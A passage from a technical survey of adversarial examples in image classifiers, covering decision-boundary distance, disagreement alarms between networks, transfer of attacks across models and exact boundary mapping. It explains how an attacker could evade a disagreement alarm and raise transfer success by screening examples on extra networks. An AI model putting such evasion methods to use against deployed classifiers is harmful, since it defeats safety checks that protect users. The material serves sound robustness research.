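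Closeness to the boundary doesn't imply disagreement either. When Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 98 of 100 photographs were within 0.25 of its boundary. The network was 95.25% accurate, and two networks with that accuracy must agree on at least 90.5% of the test images. Most photographs are therefore close to the boundaries of both networks but get the same label from both.

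The variance within a Bayesian model is more closely related to disagreement between seeds. A Bayesian model combines many models that fit the training data, weighted by how plausible they are. It uses their average prediction as its confidence and the variance of their predictions as its uncertainty. But the variance can be large even when every model predicts the same label, for example when there are two classes and the models' "cat" probabilities range from 0.51 to 0.99. It can also be tiny when the labels conflict, as when the probabilities range from 0.49 to 0.51.

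### Errors that look certain

The hardest case for all of these measures is an image that a model misclassifies with high confidence. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for such images in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model with smooth outputs, on small two-class problems such as telling a 3 from an 8. For each input, they looked for the smallest change that made the model give the wrong label with over 95% confidence, without raising its uncertainty above the level for the original input.

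The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, although its confidence was often about 94.8%, just short of the target. Removing the condition on uncertainty barely reduced the size of the changes. Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks. On unaltered data, these networks generally had higher confidence and lower uncertainty when they were right. On the altered inputs, this pattern reversed, and the networks were often wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty.

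Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures can't serve as a defence. Their experiment shows that a Bayesian model's uncertainty can be low where the model is wrong. Their Gaussian processes learned from only 750 examples each, so the experiment doesn't establish how common these errors are for large networks.

Comparing networks trained from different seeds can still help with such an image. A single network computes its confidence with the same function that produced the mistake, whereas a network trained from another seed may have its boundary elsewhere and give the correct label. However, the altered inputs also considerably reduced the accuracy of an ordinary neural network and of a Gaussian process trained on other data, so disagreement with those models would have revealed only some of the errors.

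### Disagreement as an alarm

Shu and colleagues suggest having several networks label each image and, if any two disagree, sending the image to a person or to other classifiers for further checks. They admit that this won't solve the problem of adversarial examples that fool all the networks. They also point out that nobody knows in advance how many networks will be right in a given uncertainty region. They didn't test the proposal, so it isn't clear how often it would flag clean images.

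A system that declines to answer wherever competing models conflict could decline many cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the share it declines is the ambiguity. Adding a network can raise that share but never lower it. For the five MobileNets, the test errors allow an alarm rate on the CIFAR-10 test images anywhere from 0.4%, if the networks make almost all the same mistakes, to 37%, if no two networks make a mistake on the same image.

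*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a related defence that needs no alarm, in which another near-optimal model replaces the original after an attack. The replacement can do better on the attacked images only if the two models disagree on enough of them, so this defence also depends on having sufficiently different models.

In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) built a detector meant to have a different boundary from the original network's. The original network supplies the label, and the detector, a second network, only checks it. In one version, the detector learns from images cut into four or nine overlapping blocks and rearranged in a fixed order. In another, it has the same design as the original network, but training repeatedly sets to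 zero the weights that mattered most in the original.

They compared these detectors with a pair of networks that differed only in their initial weights. The table gives the percentage of images for which an attack on the original network made both networks give the same wrong label and so went undetected. Projected gradient descent is similar to the basic iterative method but starts from a random point near the image.

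| Attack | MNIST: new initial weights | MNIST: nine rearranged blocks | CIFAR-10: new initial weights | CIFAR-10: nine rearranged blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 48.0 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Basic iterative | 62.3 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 25.6 |
| Projected gradient descent | 71.3 | 23.5 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 49.8 | 24.3 | 63.7 | 31.9 |

Changing only the initial weights left many attacks undetected. Rearranging the blocks improved detection in seven of the eight comparisons, but between 15% and 32% of the images still went undetected. The MNIST attacks were large, shifting pixels by up to 0.2 or 0.3, so a weaker attack might fool the second network less often.

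The detector also flags many clean images. On CIFAR-10, the nine-block detector caught 79% of the Carlini and Wagner images but flagged 26% of the clean ones. If one image in 100 were adversarial, only about one in 34 flagged images would be adversarial. The version that suppresses important weights did no better on CIFAR-10, catching 64% to 68% of the adversarial images and flagging 28% to 31% of the clean ones.

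These false-alarm rates are inconsistent with the accuracies in the same paper. On MNIST, the original network has a test error of 1.16% and the nine-block detector 1.32%, so they can disagree on at most 2.5% of the test images. Yet the paper gives false-alarm rates of 11% to 19%. The rates also vary with the attack, although the clean images should be the same for every attack. As printed, the accuracies and false-alarm rates can't both come from the same test images. Alam and colleagues may have measured them on different ones.

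An attacker who knows about the alarm can try to fool both networks at once. When Alam and colleagues tested this, such an attacker succeeded no more often on MNIST than one who was unaware of the alarm, but did succeed more often on CIFAR-10. They argue that stronger attacks of this kind change the image visibly and so defeat their own purpose. But some of the L2 distances they report for these changes are impossible, reaching 54.4 on MNIST, where no two images can be more than 28 apart. They also used only a one-step attack in this test, and a multi-step attack may need smaller changes.

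Requiring more disagreement to trigger the alarm would reduce false alarms. With ten networks, an alarm that needs 30% of the pairs to disagree would not go off when a single network is mistaken, but it would also miss cases where a single network is right and the other nine are wrong.

An alarm based on disagreement can't flag an image that all the networks misclassify in the same way, because their labels match just as they do on an image they all classify correctly. An attacker who knows about the alarm therefore has a reason to look for such images. Adding networks leaves fewer of them but causes more false alarms, and an image that every seed misclassifies in the same way will still go undetected.

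## Transferable adversarial regions, where many models err together

An attacker can more easily find an image that every network misclassifies in the same way when adversarial examples transfer well between networks. Published transfer rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because studies count different things.

### What counts as transfer

Take a clean image with correct label $y$, and an altered version $x'$ that fools one model, the source. The altered image transfers if it also fools a second model, the target. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also succeed on the target:

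$$P\big(f_T(x') \neq y \,\big|\, f_S(x') \neq y\big),$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the labels that the source and the target give. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use this measure and leave out images that either model mislabels before the attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, instead divides by all the attacked images, including those on which the attack failed against the source. If an attack on 100 images fools the source on 80, and 60 of those 80 also fool the target, the first method gives 75% and the second 60%.

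Adversarial directions can also transfer between models. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) defines a direction as adversarial for a model if some step along it, however long, changes a correct label to a wrong one. Two models can share such a direction even if one errs after a step of 1 and the other only after a step of 50.

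A transferable adversarial region is a set of points near a clean image that all the compared models misclassify. This definition is stricter than the test Shu and colleagues applied to their boxes, which required every network to misclassify many samples but not necessarily the same ones. If the models have continuous scores, a transferable adversarial region has as many dimensions as the images, for the same reason that a single model's misclassified region does.

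*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) also considers which wrong label each model gives. Two models make the same mistake if their wrong labels match, and different mistakes otherwise. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and the attack fully transfers only if the target model gives that label.

### How far a change must overshoot

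The two linear classifiers from the earlier two-pixel example, with the scores $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.6$ and $5x_1 - 3$, illustrate why the size of the change matters. Both boundaries are 0.2 from the image (0.8, 0.5). A step of 0.21 along the first classifier's shortest path fools only the first. The second changes its label after a step of about 0.33 in that direction. In general, if the target's flat boundary is at distance $r_T$ and the two shortest paths meet at an angle $\theta$, the step must be longer than

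$$\frac{r_T}{\cos\theta}.$$

An attack that stops just past the source model's decision boundary will often fail to transfer, even if the target model's boundary is similar. A longer step in the same direction may fool both models.

### Twenty-five shared directions

An attack that follows the gradient finds one direction per image. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how many perpendicular directions lead to errors, and how many of those also fool a second model. Their method tilts a set of perpendicular directions so that each makes the same angle with the gradient. For $k$ perpendicular directions, the squared cosines of these angles add up to at most 1, so each cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. If fooling the model requires the loss (the error measure that training minimises) to rise by $\gamma$, and the gradient $g$ predicts this rise accurately, changes of length $\varepsilon$ allow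 at most

$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor$$

directions, up to the number of pixels. (The paper inverts this ratio when it applies the result, and so describes $k$ as rising with $\gamma$ and falling with $\varepsilon$. The proof implies the reverse.) Nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most errors.

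In the two-pixel example, the shortest path to the first classifier's boundary points along (−0.6, 0.8). The directions (−0.99, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.99) are perpendicular and lie at 45 degrees on either side of that path. Moving along either one reaches the boundary at a distance of $0.2 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.28.

For a flat boundary at distance $r$, the formula becomes $(\varepsilon/r)^2$. A boundary 0.75 away gives 44 directions for changes of length 5 and 177 for changes of length 10, so a high count doesn't require a curved boundary. By contrast, the search by Paiton and colleagues would find only one direction for a single flat boundary.

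Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to two pairs of MNIST networks, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 5, or about 46 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average number that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random changes in the spanned space that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
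| Random changes in the spanned space that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair, while the convolutional pair shares only about two directions. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) calls such directions a good indicator of the size of the adversarial space, although they don't form a basis for it. But the count depends heavily on how large a change to the input is allowed, so two counts are comparable only if they use the same limit and the boundaries are equally far from the inputs.

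The last two rows of the table also need careful interpretation. If the boundary were flat, half the random changes in the spanned space would point away from it. A 99% success rate means either that the boundary is also close on the opposite side, or that the random changes combined the directions with only positive weights. The paper doesn't specify which. Positive weights would explain why mixtures transfer more often than single directions. With 44 directions, each one is 81 degrees from the gradient, but a random positive mixture is typically only about 30 degrees from it, because the parts perpendicular to the gradient largely cancel.

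Another search looked for errors only within the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 directions, of which 0.45 transferred. Its first direction transferred for 17% of the images, compared with 95% for a step along the gradient. This may be because the search can find smaller changes than the gradient step, and smaller changes overshoot the decision boundary less.

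### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. They followed one line from each test image towards the nearest test image with a different label, one towards an adversarial example and one towards a random point that the source model labels differently. They recorded where each model's label first changed along each line. The models were a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), an SVM and a neural network.

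For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source's boundary. For the logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary towards another class was about 4 away, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. For the neural network, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average gap to another network was 0.32. A change of length 5 goes well beyond both boundaries on average, but it could still fail on individual images. The SVM was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source, probably because of how it combines its separate boundaries for the ten classes.

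With an adversarially trained target, the average gap rose only to 0.63. Adding this to 1.64 gives 2.27, still less than half the permitted change. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training barely moves the boundary and mainly spoils the gradients a direct attack uses. This may be true of the early form of adversarial training they tested, but Paiton and colleagues later measured boundaries several times farther away in an adversarially trained network.

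### Transferring a chosen label

On ImageNet, it is much easier to make an adversarial example on one network that fools another than one that makes the other network give a label the attacker chose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 photographs that five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly. They made adversarial examples from these photographs using one network, or four at once, and tested them on a network that the attack had not used. They measured the size of each change to a photograph as the root mean square over all colour values.

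| Networks attacked | Attacker's aim | Average change, in grey levels | Success on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any wrong label | 23 | 61% to 95% |
| One | A chosen label | 23 | 0% to 4% |
| Four | Any wrong label | 17 | 94% to 100% |
| Four | A chosen label | 30 | 11% to 46% |

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% got irrelevant labels and 2% got labels close in meaning to the target label. Of those made on four networks, 76% got irrelevant labels and 18% got labels close to the target. Liu and colleagues judged these matches themselves because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

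Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, yet the boundaries line up well when drawn in a plane through one photograph. The step-length formula can reconcile these results. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so two random directions have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would also look close to zero, but with flat boundaries it would allow transfer after a step 20 times the target's boundary distance. Cubuk and colleagues found that shifts of 0.2 grey levels already reduce the accuracy of ImageNet networks considerably, so a change of 23 grey levels can be long enough. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes below 2 grey levels, the images still fooled the source network but didn't transfer well.

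The same calculation suggests why attacking several networks helps. Suppose the gradients of all the networks have pairwise cosines of $c$. The average of $k$ of them then has a cosine of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

with the gradient of a new network. For $c = 0.05$ and $k = 4$ this is about 0.093, which reduces the necessary step from 20 times the boundary distance to about 11. The parts specific to each network partly cancel, and the shared part remains.

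The plane through the photograph, which showed an anemone fish, also suggests why labels chosen by an attacker rarely transfer. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. Each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels in the plane, so an attack confined to it couldn't produce most labels. Along the gradient, the three ResNets first switched to the same wrong label, "orange", but farther out the networks' labels differed. VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct region. The other networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example in it wouldn't transfer. The hole resembles the cracks that Shu and colleagues describe, though it may be part of a larger region that extends outside the plane.

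When an attack doesn't aim for a particular label, models more often make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues found that in most transfers the models gave the same wrong label, though in a notable minority they gave different wrong labels. They explain both results by non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that people don't use. An attack that adds such a pattern leads two models to the same wrong label if they respond to it in the same way, but to different wrong labels if, for example, one associates it with frogs and the other with horses.

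In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues had already proposed that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same non-robust features. They trained networks of several designs on images altered to fool one network, labeled with the wrong classes that the alterations suggested. If shared features cause transfer, the designs that learned most from these images should also be fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples, and the results supported this.

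*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that targeted adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on slightly robust source networks than on ordinary or highly robust ones. These examples carry more of the source's internal features over to other networks, so the attack relies less on a few fragile features that the target may lack.

### When theory guarantees a shared direction

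For simple models, the data alone can force two classifiers to share a weakness. Suppose that a linear classifier with weights $w$ of length 1 labels every training image correctly, and that its smallest distance to a training image, its margin, is $\gamma$. Let $w^*$ and $\gamma^*$ be the weights and margin of the classifier with the widest possible margin. Charles and colleagues use the fact that $w^*$ is a weighted sum of training images to derive a bound equivalent to

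$$w \cdot w^* \geq \frac{\gamma}{\gamma^*} > 0.$$

The weight vector of every accurate linear classifier is therefore less than 90 degrees from $w^*$. A long enough step against $w^*$ changes the label that all these classifiers give to any positive training image, and a long enough step along $w^*$ does the same for negative images.

The required step length is less certain. A step just over $\gamma^*$ is enough to change the label of the training image nearest to each classifier's boundary. Charles and colleagues then claim that one fixed length works for every training image and every accurate classifier, which doesn't follow. For example, let the positive points be (0, 1) and (100, 1) and the negative point (0, −1). The widest-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, and its margin is 1. The classifier with the score $x_1 + 0.01x_2$ also labels all three points correctly, but the point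 (100, 1) must move down by 10,001 before its label changes. For other accurate classifiers, the required step can be arbitrarily long.

Another of their theorems covers two classifiers, each trained on an independent sample of $n$ images. It guarantees a shared direction for most images if $n is large enough and both classifiers are confident on nearly all their training images. But the guarantee weakens as the boundary gets closer to the data. With 60,000 images, it disappears once the longest image vector is more than about 122 times the distance from a confidently classified image to the boundary. For example, if the longest image has length 20 and the boundary is 0.1 from a confidently classified image, the ratio is 200, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

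For two-layer ReLU networks with nonnegative output weights, the theorem uses the fact that one of the two classes has a convex region. Any point in that region leaves it if moved far enough in the direction from any training image inside the region to any training image outside it. This is true for every such network that labels the two images correctly, so these networks all share the direction.

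The theorem is correct but has little bearing on adversarial examples. If the first image is a 3 and the second a 7, a full step from the first lands on the second, so the true label changes too. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that they study directions without limiting the size of the change.

Their results also suggest that transfer depends on the source model. The direction for ReLU networks works on linear classifiers, but the widest-margin direction for linear classifiers can fail on ReLU networks. For example, let the positive points be (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and the negative point (0, −1), and let the network output "positive" when $|x_1| > 1/2$. The widest-margin direction for linear classifiers points straight up from the negative point, and the network never changes its label along it. The numerical example in their appendix doesn't demonstrate this failure, because its network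 gives all three points the same label.

In an MNIST experiment with 50 neural networks and 50 SVMs, adversarial examples made on neural networks often fooled other networks and, to some extent, SVMs. Examples made on SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that shared changes exist for a wider range of models, under the strong assumption that a smooth generator produces images from random noise. If two classifiers disagree with probability at most $\delta$, its guarantee for a change that fools both is only $2\delta$ weaker than its guarantee for a change that fools one. As with other concentration results, some of these changes may produce images that really belong to the other class.

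### Shifting images towards another class

Tramèr and colleagues studied a shared direction that can be computed without a model, the difference between the average images of two classes. They shifted MNIST 3s and 7s by a length of 4 towards the average of the other class. The digits stayed readable, with a faint "ghost" of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

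Their theorem describes when such a shift should work on a model that first turns the image into features and then applies a linear classifier to them. The classifier's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. Let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between them, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the parts of the shift along that difference and at right angles to it, both in units of half the distance between the averages. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, the condition is

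$$E(-y\alpha) \geq 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,E(|\beta|).$$

Shifting a typical image about one unit towards the other class brings it to the boundary. The second term allows for the sideways part pushing the image back.

The proof has a mistake in that term. A direction at right angles to the class difference can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$ with the weights, not $1-\Delta$. For the quadratic model, where $\Delta$ is 0.51, correcting this raises the factor in front of $E(|\beta|)$ from 0.96 to 1.69. Tramèr and colleagues report that the quadratic model and the fully connected network satisfy the condition, but both would need rechecking. The measured falls in accuracy don't depend on the proof.

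### Whether transfer is universal

Shu and colleagues claim that transfer is not universal. In their 2022 data, images of the digit 1 altered by the fast gradient sign method fooled none of the nine networks that the attack had not targeted, but images from two other attacks fooled each of the nine at least 62% of the time.

The zero for the fast gradient sign method is also less striking than it seems because, as Liu and colleagues point out, all the examples that a fast gradient attack produces from one image lie on one line. In its standard form, the attack therefore tests only one direction. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), whose models include two copies of the same ImageNet network trained from different seeds, suggests that attacks that fool their source model less often may transfer better, so poor transfer isn't a general property of simple attacks.

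Researchers had also described failures of transfer well before 2022. Tramèr and colleagues stated the strong hypothesis that if two models are accurate but not robust, adversarial examples for one will fool the other, then built a counterexample. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell images of 3s from images of 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. To build the counterexample, they altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

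The product of the two central pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A linear model can't compute a product, so it still relies on the digit's shape, but the quadratic model learns to use the two pixels. Ordinary adversarial changes to the shape fool only the linear model. Reversing the sign of one of these pixels fools only the quadratic model. The paper describes reversing both, but that would leave the product unchanged. An attacker can fool both models by combining the two changes, so the models share an adversarial region, but an attack on only one of them doesn't reach it.

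Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also says that an attacker who trains a separate model "relies somewhat on luck" for transfer, so the claim that transfer isn't universal is correct but not new. Evidence that transfer can fail between networks with the same design and training data is more useful, because the counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues needs two kinds of model and artificial images. The LeNets of Shu and colleagues provide some of this evidence, but only for one digit, and the networks' accuracies differ.

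### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested transfer between seeds on a much larger scale. On MNIST, they trained one convolutional network as the source and 100 targets that differed from it only in initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 networks and 100 test images.

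On average, an MNIST adversarial example fooled 8% of the target models, and 2% of the targets gave it the same wrong label as the source model. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 36% and 23%. The wrong labels therefore matched in about a quarter of the transfers on MNIST and nearly two thirds on CIFAR-10, compared with one in nine if targets chose among the nine wrong labels at random.

These rates are low partly because the attack moves along the source model's boundary and returns examples very close to it. The step-length formula predicts that such examples transfer poorly, and an attacker who wanted transfer would move farther past the boundary. The experiment is good evidence that models trained from different seeds have different boundaries, but its rates probably underestimate how much transfer an attacker can achieve.

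Katzir and Elovici mainly study whether an attacker can know in advance that a particular example will work. They imagine someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. They conclude that prediction is practically impossible without access to the target model.

Their own figures suggest that an attacker can do better than this. For each example, let $p$ be the share of targets that it fools. On CIFAR-10, $p$ has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard deviation would be 0.48 if every example fooled either all the targets or none, so most examples must come close to one of these extremes. Given that an example fools one randomly chosen target, the probability that it also fools another is

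$$\frac{E(p^2)}{E(p)} = \frac{0.45^2 + 0.36^2}{0.36} \approx 0.92.$$

An attacker could therefore train one extra network, keep only the examples that fool it, and raise the expected success rate from 36% to about 92%. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a rise from 8% to nearly 50%. Testing on more networks should help further. The attack could still fail, and the method assumes that the attacker knows the target's design and training data.

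Katzir and Elovici also made matching sets of examples on two source networks with different seeds. The sets had the same result 80% of the time, but only 27% after they excluded cases where neither set succeeded. This shows that the choice of source matters, but not that the result for a given example is unpredictable, because the comparison involves two different altered images.

Predicting which examples will transfer is harder if the attacker doesn't know the type of model. When the targets were random forests, which combine many decision trees, the MNIST examples fooled 74% of them on average, but the correlation between an example's success on neural networks and on forests was only 0.24. The high average fits the idea that attacks transfer more easily to simpler models. However, forests may also be sensitive to random changes of the same size, so testing those would be a useful control.

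### Training networks to err differently

If shared features cause transfer, training two networks to use different features should reduce it. In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) first trained pairs of MNIST networks to keep a chosen distance between their weights, but found no relation between this distance and transfer. In a late layer, one network's features remained almost a linear function of the other's, so two networks with very different weights can still compute nearly the same thing.

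They then penalised this linear relation directly. During training, a regression predicts the second network's features from the first's, and $R^2$ is the share of their variation that it explains. The penalty is approximately

$$-\log(1 - R^2),$$

which is zero if the regression explains nothing and grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. In one example, after reducing each network's features to their main direction of variation, $R^2$ fell from 0.991 to 0.605.

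Transfer fell considerably for one-step and iterative attacks on both convolutional and fully connected networks, but the benefit shrank as the perturbations grew. Average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for the fully connected ones. Wiedeman and Wang call the effect on accuracy minimal, but the fully connected networks' error rate more than doubled.

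The method doesn't make either network robust on its own, and an attacker with access to both can search for a change that fools both. The method could still make a disagreement alarm harder to evade, because fewer attacks on one network would fool the other. The experiment also supports the idea that shared features cause attacks to transfer, since the networks within each comparison had the same design and training data.

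### Larger models and shared pretraining

It is unclear whether adversarial examples should transfer more or less as models grow. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarizes findings that transfer is higher between models with similar designs, lower capacity and high test accuracy. Larger networks usually have more capacity, which should reduce transfer, but they are also usually more accurate, which should increase it.

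Adversarial examples don't always transfer better between similar designs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of the photographs, slightly more than examples from the two larger ResNets (82% and 79%). *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* also found that VGG networks were the best sources of transferable examples, and that transfer can be one-sided, since examples from VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2 but the reverse was much less common. The same comparison suggests that distinctive features of newer designs may confine transfer to networks of the same family.

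Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* that such tests are unreliable because convolutional networks share biases from their design. An attack that transfers well among them may do worse on a vision transformer.

Transfer also depends on the training objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares a ResNet-18 trained on labels with one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image without using labels. Attacks made against one network had little effect on the other. Two large models with different kinds of pretraining might therefore share fewer weaknesses than two classifiers trained on the same labels.

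Shared pretraining could have the opposite effect. If two models use the same image encoder without changing its weights, an attack that alters the encoder's output affects both. Wiedeman and Wang built a small version of this, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) with two parallel paths that share some layers. The fewer layers the paths shared, the more likely it was that at least one would rebuild an attacked digit correctly. Further training can change an encoder's weights, so models that start from the same encoder may share less than these two paths did.

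None of these experiments varies model size or shared pretraining while keeping everything else the same, and none tests a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. A direct test would train pairs of models at several sizes, with some pairs starting from the same encoder and others from different ones. It would also scale each attack to the distance between the input and the boundary, because a change that far overshoots one model's boundary may barely reach another's.

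## How far the boundary can be mapped

A complete map of a decision boundary would give the label at every point of the input space, but there are too many points to check. A grid with 100 values per axis has $100^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. Even if each of MNIST's 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images. Researchers instead describe the boundary exactly on a small part of the space, draw slices or projections, estimate a few quantities from samples, or prove that a ball around an image contains no boundary.

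### Exact description

As long as no ReLU unit switches between passing on a positive input and outputting zero, the whole network is linear apart from a constant. The input space therefore divides into cells, one for each pattern of active and inactive units that occurs. Within a cell $\omega$, the scores are

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega,$$

where the matrix $A_\omega$ and the vector $b_\omega$ are constant. If the decision boundary crosses the cell, it does so along flat pieces.

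Suppose a network for two-pixel images has the hidden units $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$, and outputs "bright" if their sum exceeds 0.2. The units divide the input space into four cells, according to which units are active. Where neither is active, the sum is 0, so there is no boundary. The boundary is $x_1 = 0.7$ where only the first is active, $x_2 = 0.7$ where only the second is active, and $x_1 + x_2 = 1.2$ where both are active. The complete boundary consists of three straight segments that meet at (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7).

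*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) maps the decision boundary of trained networks, but only on a polygon in a plane through the input space. Each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line in that plane, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. The first layer is linear within each cell, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines there, which cut the cell into smaller ones. SplineCam repeats this for every layer, then draws the lines where the output scores tie. The result is exact apart from rounding errors.

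The number of cells depends heavily on the network's design. In the same MNIST slice, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 cells, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 cells for an untrained network with a single layer of 1,000 units. For VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells. Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling in their VGG networks with average pooling, so the VGG maps describe a slightly altered design.

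An exact map covers only the space inside its polygon. Humayun and colleagues followed a network's decision boundary in two slices of the input space as the network learned to tell tabby cats from Egyptian cats. The boundary hardly moved between the 50th and 100th epochs, but by the 150th it had left one of the slices completely, and a map of that slice can't show where it went.

Extending the method to more dimensions quickly becomes impractical. In $k$ dimensions, $n$ flat surfaces can produce up to

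$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}$$

cells. The table gives this limit for a single layer of 1,000 units.

| Dimensions of the slice | Largest possible number of cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 784 | 10³⁰¹ |

Actual networks can have far fewer cells than the limit, but *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

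### Why exact checking can take so long

To verify a network, it may be enough to know whether the boundary enters a particular cube of images, without mapping every cell. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast exact method for every ReLU network would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems, including many kinds of logic puzzle and scheduling. Computer scientists know of no such method, and most doubt that one exists.

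The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has variables that are true or false and conditions such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

then outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Pixels can also be grey, so each one gets a penalty of

$$0.25 - \max(0,\; 0.25 - a) - \max(0,\; a - 0.75),$$

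which is zero for black and white and positive for anything between them.

The network adds up all these outputs and labels the image "solved" if the total is below 0.1. A total that low requires every pixel to be almost black or white. Rounding the pixels then gives a solution, because a single failed condition would add at least 0.9. The network always labels a uniform mid-grey image "unsolved". The boundary therefore enters the cube of possible images exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding out whether the boundary enters the cube is as hard as solving the puzzle.

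NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check than one that encodes a difficult puzzle, but no known method guarantees this in advance.

### What slices and projections distort

A flat slice preserves distances, but how far the boundary appears from an image depends on the plane chosen. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for random subspaces, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 2$, implies that the boundary in a random plane through a CIFAR-10 photograph is typically about 39 times as far away as the nearest boundary point in the full input space. If that nearest point is at a distance of 0.1, a random slice typically shows the boundary at about 4, while a plane containing the shortest adversarial change shows it at 0.1.

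Humayun and colleagues report that the number and size of cells vary little between randomly oriented slices through the same point, and suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the cells there. One random slice is not enough to characterise the decision boundary, because it almost entirely misses the few directions in which the boundary is closest.

SplineCam can produce images that lie exactly on the boundary in a plane through three photographs, the kind of plane that Somepalli and colleagues used. For one MNIST network, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place there.

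Projections distort distances much more. Perpendicular projection onto a random plane typically shrinks the distance between two CIFAR-10 images to 1/39 of its original length. If images on opposite sides of the boundary project to the same point, no curve in the plane can separate the classes.

Many published projections start from the outputs of a network's last hidden layer instead of from the images, which changes the distances before anything is projected. A photograph and an adversarial version only 0.1 away can produce very different outputs and appear in separate clusters. These projections can show how the network groups images, but not how small a change to the pixels would move an image into another group.

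### Voting over a small cube

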